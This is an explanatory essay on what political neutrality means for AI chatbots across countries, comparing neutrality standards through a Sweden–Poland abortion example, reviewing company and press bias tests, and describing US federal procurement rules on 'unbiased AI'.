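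Considered opinions can also depend on how people reach them. Hewitt and colleagues had Americans spend about ten minutes discussing policy proposals, including some from Meta's 2023 forum, with six chatbots. On average, opinions moved in similar directions to those in the original polls, where people had talked to each other. But the spread of opinions on the forum's proposals grew by 0.10 points on a 10-point scale, whereas it had shrunk by 0.13 in the original forum. The increase was not significantly different from the control group's, so it is safer to conclude only that the chatbots didn't bring people's opinions closer together the way the polls did.

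To find out whether people choose the kind of answers they endorse, researchers would have to record both the choices and the opinions of the same people. A company could randomly assign users to two groups, adapting answers to one group's politics without telling them and letting the other group pick a political perspective. It could record how often each group came back, then show everyone both kinds of answer and ask which they would rather have had. Hall proposes similar comparisons, and would also ask people which version they would want other users to get.

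## What political neutrality means across countries

In a large American experiment, supporters of both parties liked neutral answers best. But an answer that Americans find neutral may look partisan elsewhere, because a chatbot can only be neutral between particular sides, and the sides differ from country to country. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that ChatGPT's default version should be as neutral as possible, but that "neutral" means different things to different people (Schaul, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, 2026).

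### Five standards and one question

People who call a chatbot neutral may mean that it refuses to take sides, gives each side equal space, weights views by public support, follows expert evidence, or gives every user the same answer. Suppose a woman in Sweden and a woman in Poland each ask whether abortion should be legal on request. Swedish law allows it in the first 18 weeks of pregnancy. Polish law allows abortion only if the pregnancy endangers the woman's life or health or results from a crime. More than nine in ten Swedes think abortion should be legal in most cases, while Poles are much more evenly split.

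| Standard | Answer in Sweden | Answer in Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to take sides | No argument, which leaves a liberal law unchallenged | No argument, which leaves a near-ban unchallenged |
| Equal space | Half the answer for a view that few Swedes hold | Half the answer for each of two large camps |
| Weight by public support | Almost entirely the case for legal abortion | Something close to an even split |
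| Follow expert evidence | Medical findings, with the moral question left open | The same findings and the same open question |
| Same answer for everyone | One text | The same text, which readers may judge differently |

Giving each side equal space requires deciding what the sides are, and they differ by country. No party in the Swedish parliament proposes a ban on abortion, so a Swedish debate might be about the time limit. A Polish answer that covered only the time limit would leave out one of the country's main political camps.

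Weighting views by public support avoids that problem but can silence small groups. If 95 per cent of Swedes and 55 per cent of Poles took the more liberal view, a 200-word answer would give opponents 90 words in Poland but only 10 in Sweden, which is too few to explain a moral position.

The medical evidence on abortion is the same in Sweden and Poland, but it covers only part of the political question. Doctors can say how safe an abortion is at ten weeks, but not whether a fetus has a right to life. The World Health Organization's recommendation that countries decriminalise abortion combines medical findings with a judgement about women's rights. A chatbot that repeated it would sound conventional in Stockholm but partisan in much of Poland.

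### The shifting midpoint

Giving everyone the same answer treats users equally, but they won't all find it equally balanced. Suppose political positions run from 1 (furthest left) to 10 (furthest right), and the midpoint of public debate is 4 in one country and 7 in another. Readers in the first country will find an answer at 5.5 right-leaning, while readers in the second will find it left-leaning.

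Moving the answer to 4 would match the first country's midpoint but put the chatbot 3 points to the left of the second's. A company might instead average the midpoints, weighted by number of users. If three-quarters of its users live in the first country, the average is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 7 = 4.75. That answer is 0.75 points from the first country's midpoint but 2.25 points from that of the second, which has fewer users.

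In a Washington Post test that Schaul describes, for example, OpenAI's model endorsed single-payer healthcare, in which the government pays for everyone's care, and the newspaper counted this as left-leaning. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that even conservatives accept such systems in most other English-speaking countries.

Before their country's 2026 election, Swedish researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 issues, such as whether to nationalise schools, and compared the texts with the Swedish parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models were mostly near the middle of Swedish politics. Only Grok deviated clearly, on migration, crime and gender. Americans, by contrast, had judged nearly all of 24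 earlier models to be left-leaning, according to Stanford GSB.

These two results fit the idea of a shifting midpoint but don't prove it, because the researchers used different models and methods. The Swedish team classified texts as positive, negative or neutral, and most of GPT's were neutral. A model that avoids taking sides may end up near the middle without having moderate opinions.

A single left-right scale also hides differences between countries. A country can be left of another on taxes and right of it on migration, which is why researchers at the University of Copenhagen and their colleagues placed models on two axes, one for economic policy and one for freedom and authority. Midpoints also move over time. According to the LessWrong reply, many Republicans used to cite the evidence against tariffs, so a model that still cites it now sounds less Republican without having changed.

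### How companies and journalists measure neutrality

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On immigration, for example, one version is a neutral question about the border's role in security and the economy, while another calls migration an invasion and asks why the army isn't stopping it.

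GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions received the most biased answers.

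OpenAI also estimates that under 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. But most conversations aren't about politics. If 1 per cent of answers were political, up to 1 per cent of those could show signs of bias under that estimate. The test also left out answers that rely on web search.

The topics came from American party platforms and cultural disputes, and OpenAI began with American English. The company says early results suggest that the test works globally, because the main kinds of bias are the same across regions. This argument is weak because a grader who knows only American politics can't tell which sides a Polish answer has left out, though one-sided coverage may well be a fault everywhere.

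Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) followed in November. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to argue for the Democrats' health policy and another to argue for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether a model had helped equally well with both. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

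The scores on this measure were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Anthropic also counted how often answers acknowledged opposing views, and on 24 November it corrected Sonnet 4.5's figure from 28 to 35 per cent.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, supplied the test, the grader and two of the six models, but the grading seems fairly robust. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet's verdicts on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 per cent. A bigger concern is that Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt that asks for balance but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect the missing instructions.

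Anthropic says it focused on American politics and didn't assess other countries. Its method could be used elsewhere, since a Polish team could write pairs of prompts about Polish politics. But each pair has only two sides, so a model could treat both equally while ignoring the other parties in a six-party parliament.

In a simpler test published in June 2026, The Washington Post put political questions from the earlier American study to six models and asked for answers of at most 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments: 80 per cent for GPT-5.5, 70 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 for Gab's Arya, 43 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for Grok 4.3 and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gab markets Arya as a conservative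 model.

OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said it couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic objected that people rarely use Claude this way. The LessWrong writer repeated the test on two of the models and got similar results with the Post's instructions, then removed those instructions step by step. The table shows the percentage of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

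| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0 | 16.7 |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8 | 0.0 |

The last step kept a question only if at least 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The filter is sensible for the United States, but it would keep different questions in Britain, where few Conservatives want to abolish public healthcare.

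The reply casts doubt on the Post's headline figure but doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is neutral. An answer can set out both cases and still favour one. When AI graders rescored the answers from the last row for any preference, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's leaned at least slightly left, compared with 29.5 per cent of Claude's. The same model was one-sided or slanted in 16 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the instructions, the questions and the definition used.

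Graders also have their own midpoint. In *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), three AI judges scored texts from −100 (fully right) to 100 (fully left) and gave a deliberately balanced text an average of 15.5. In the main test, Llama scored 38.6 and Grok −7.8, which makes Llama look far more partisan. Measured from 15.5 instead of zero, they are about equally far from the middle, with Llama 23.1 points to the left and Grok 23.3 points to the right. One balanced text is too little to recalibrate the whole scale, but its score makes a small lean in such a test hard to interpret.

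### Can a chatbot be neutral at all?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that better tests can't solve the problem, because full neutrality doesn't exist. A moderate view is still a political view. Silence helps whichever side is already stronger, and refusing to discuss abortion would do this in both Sweden and Poland. Trying to be neutral also favours values such as tolerance and civility, which some movements reject. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, since a developer's intentions are hidden and the effects of an answer are uncertain.

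A chatbot can lean politically because the people who write its training text and rate its answers have opinions. Even a model that is balanced on average can lean in a particular answer because it chooses words partly at random.

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways developers can approximate political neutrality. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

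| Applies to | Approximation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refuse | The user gets no help |
| One answer | Give related facts without answering directly | The answer may frustrate or confuse |
| One answer | Present all reasonable views | Long answers, and weak views may look strong |
| One answer | Label the answer's bias | The bias can still persuade |
| One chatbot | Answer all users alike | The answer may suit nobody well |
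| One chatbot | Mirror each user's politics | Users hear less from the other side |
| One chatbot | Publish the chatbot's leanings | The leanings remain |
| All chatbots | Offer chatbots with different leanings | Confusion, and some may be unsafe |

Some of these are incompatible. The researchers write the fifth as *M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*), meaning that chatbot *M* gives roughly the same answer to question *x* whether the user's details are *K* or *L*. If *K* is "lives in Sweden" and *L* is "lives in Poland", users in both countries get roughly the same answer to a question about abortion. A chatbot that mirrors each user's politics can't meet this condition, because it deliberately varies its answers by user.

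The researchers also tested which approach four models took on questions centred on the United States. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3 per cent of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about 21 per cent. For questions based on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the researchers wanted a direct answer rather than several views. GPT-4o gave one 65 per cent of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 69 per cent of its answers. These models are old, but the researchers' choice to treat universal rights as settled is still interesting. It is defensible, but it isn't neutral towards governments that reject some of those rights.

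A narrower neutrality may still be possible, as Fisher and colleagues themselves discuss. A company could justify its rules without claiming that any way of life is superior, provided people accept a few basic values such as tolerance. Similarly, a chatbot can be fair to two Polish parties on a list of agreed questions, just as a referee can be fair to both teams without having a neutral view of whether football matters.

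Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan makes a different objection in Schaul's article. She says neutrality is only one of the things people value, and worries more about answers that harm vulnerable groups. Andrew Hall, who co-authored the American experiment, is more in favor of neutrality. He was surprised that only Gemini consistently presented both sides in the Post's test.

The argument that perfect neutrality is impossible is sound, but it gives companies little practical guidance. Chatbots can still be more or less neutral, and one that helps one party three times as well as another is clearly further from neutral than one that helps both about equally. The argument is more useful as a reason to be wary of any company that calls its chatbot "neutral" without saying between whom.

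### Whose standard should apply?

One position is that a company should set a single global standard of political neutrality. Outsiders can then test it easily, because any difference between countries in an answer about values is a fault. A government also can't demand a more flattering version. But companies have built their main tests around American disputes, so the global standard could easily be an American one.

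A second position allows local standards within human-rights limits. Majorities in all four countries in Meta's 2023 public forum supported it. It also fits Fisher and colleagues' suggestion that companies publish a separate "political nutrition label" for each country and language, listing a model's leanings and their likely sources. This position also addresses some odd results of strict balance. In the Post's test, for example, only Gemini offered an argument for conquering territory, which an American may consider thorough but someone in the territory concerned may not.

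Local standards are weakest where the government controls public debate. Suppose opinion would centre on 5 on a political scale if everyone could speak freely, but years of censorship have moved the midpoint of the opinions people express to 7. A chatbot that adopts 7 as neutral rewards the censor. Human-rights limits would stop it from endorsing torture, but not from adopting the government's view of taxes or a border dispute. OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts doesn't help much, because the midpoint of opinion isn't a fact.

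Altman proposes letting users decide. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) promises objectivity by default, with settings that change how ChatGPT communicates facts but not the facts themselves. Letting users choose a viewpoint respects their freedom more than having a chatbot guess it. In practice, the two can be hard to separate. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found that switching on memory moved ChatGPT's election answers slightly towards the user's own party.

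The remaining approach is to present several views and say who holds them. For the abortion question, the chatbot could give the Polish user the main Polish positions and add a sentence noting that neighbouring countries have settled the matter differently. This seems the most robust approach because the chatbot doesn't have to find a midpoint. But someone still has to decide which views are reasonable, and the answer takes more room than the Post's 30 words.

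### The American rule for federal purchases

The United States government has written its own idea of neutrality into its rules for buying AI. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and that developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

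The exception for judgements that users can see makes the order milder than its title suggests. The order directs officials to let companies comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, which resembles Fisher and colleagues' idea of publishing a chatbot's leanings. It also doesn't cover chatbots sold to the public. But a company that loses a contract for breaking the rules may have to pay to remove its model.

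The order is not neutral by its own definition. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a dogma and includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among DEI's concepts. Many American social scientists study both as empirical questions. A model that reported their findings might follow the order's first principle, truth-seeking, but be seen by some officials as breaking its second, ideological neutrality.

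The Office of Management and Budget issued the guidance in December, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, help for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for information such as the results of political tests with paired prompts, details of training done abroad, and any changes made to satisfy another government's regulations. The last item could reveal some national adaptations, but only to the agency. The guidance sets no pass mark for neutrality. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable.

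Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the principles on to its buyers in a letter that May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, met more resistance to its draft contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of it, and the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the disputed parts (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

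The final clause, in effect since 19 October 2026, mostly drops that phrase and the ban on partisan judgements. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government may still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend its use at any time. The law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, adds that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could change again.

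The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memo of 20 October 2026 calls compliance mandatory and supplies model contract language for enforcing the principles. The order therefore remains in force, but what a seller must promise depends on which agency is buying. The December guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

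None of these rules covers what would count as neutral in Sweden or Poland, and American buyers have no reason to care. But a change that a company makes in training to comply with the order could affect users in other countries.

### Which conflicts are real

Some of the conflict between neutrality, accuracy and local relevance comes from treating different kinds of questions alike. For example, the woman in Poland might ask whether abortion causes breast cancer, whether she can legally have an abortion, and whether the law should change.

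The first question is factual. Large studies have found that abortion doesn't raise the risk of breast cancer, and a chatbot should report this in both countries. Giving the opposing claim equal space would be wrong. The Decoder makes a related objection to the Post's scoring, since asking for a right-leaning argument can sometimes mean asking for bad science.

The second question is about the law, so the answers for Sweden and Poland must differ. A chatbot can state that Polish law forbids most abortions without endorsing the ban.

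Only the third question needs a standard of political neutrality, but sorting the questions this way doesn't resolve the conflicts in applying one. A short answer leaves out views that a long one could include. Giving space to a view that most Swedes reject leaves less for the debate they are having. If a popular position would deny some people their rights, the chatbot has to choose between reflecting public opinion and protecting those people. Sorting the questions also doesn't help a chatbot subject to a government that bans part of the answer.

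Even a purely legal or factual answer can be political in its choice of words. The Polish abortion act uses "conceived child", while a medical textbook would use "embryo" or "fetus". A chatbot has to choose a term even when the question is only about a deadline.
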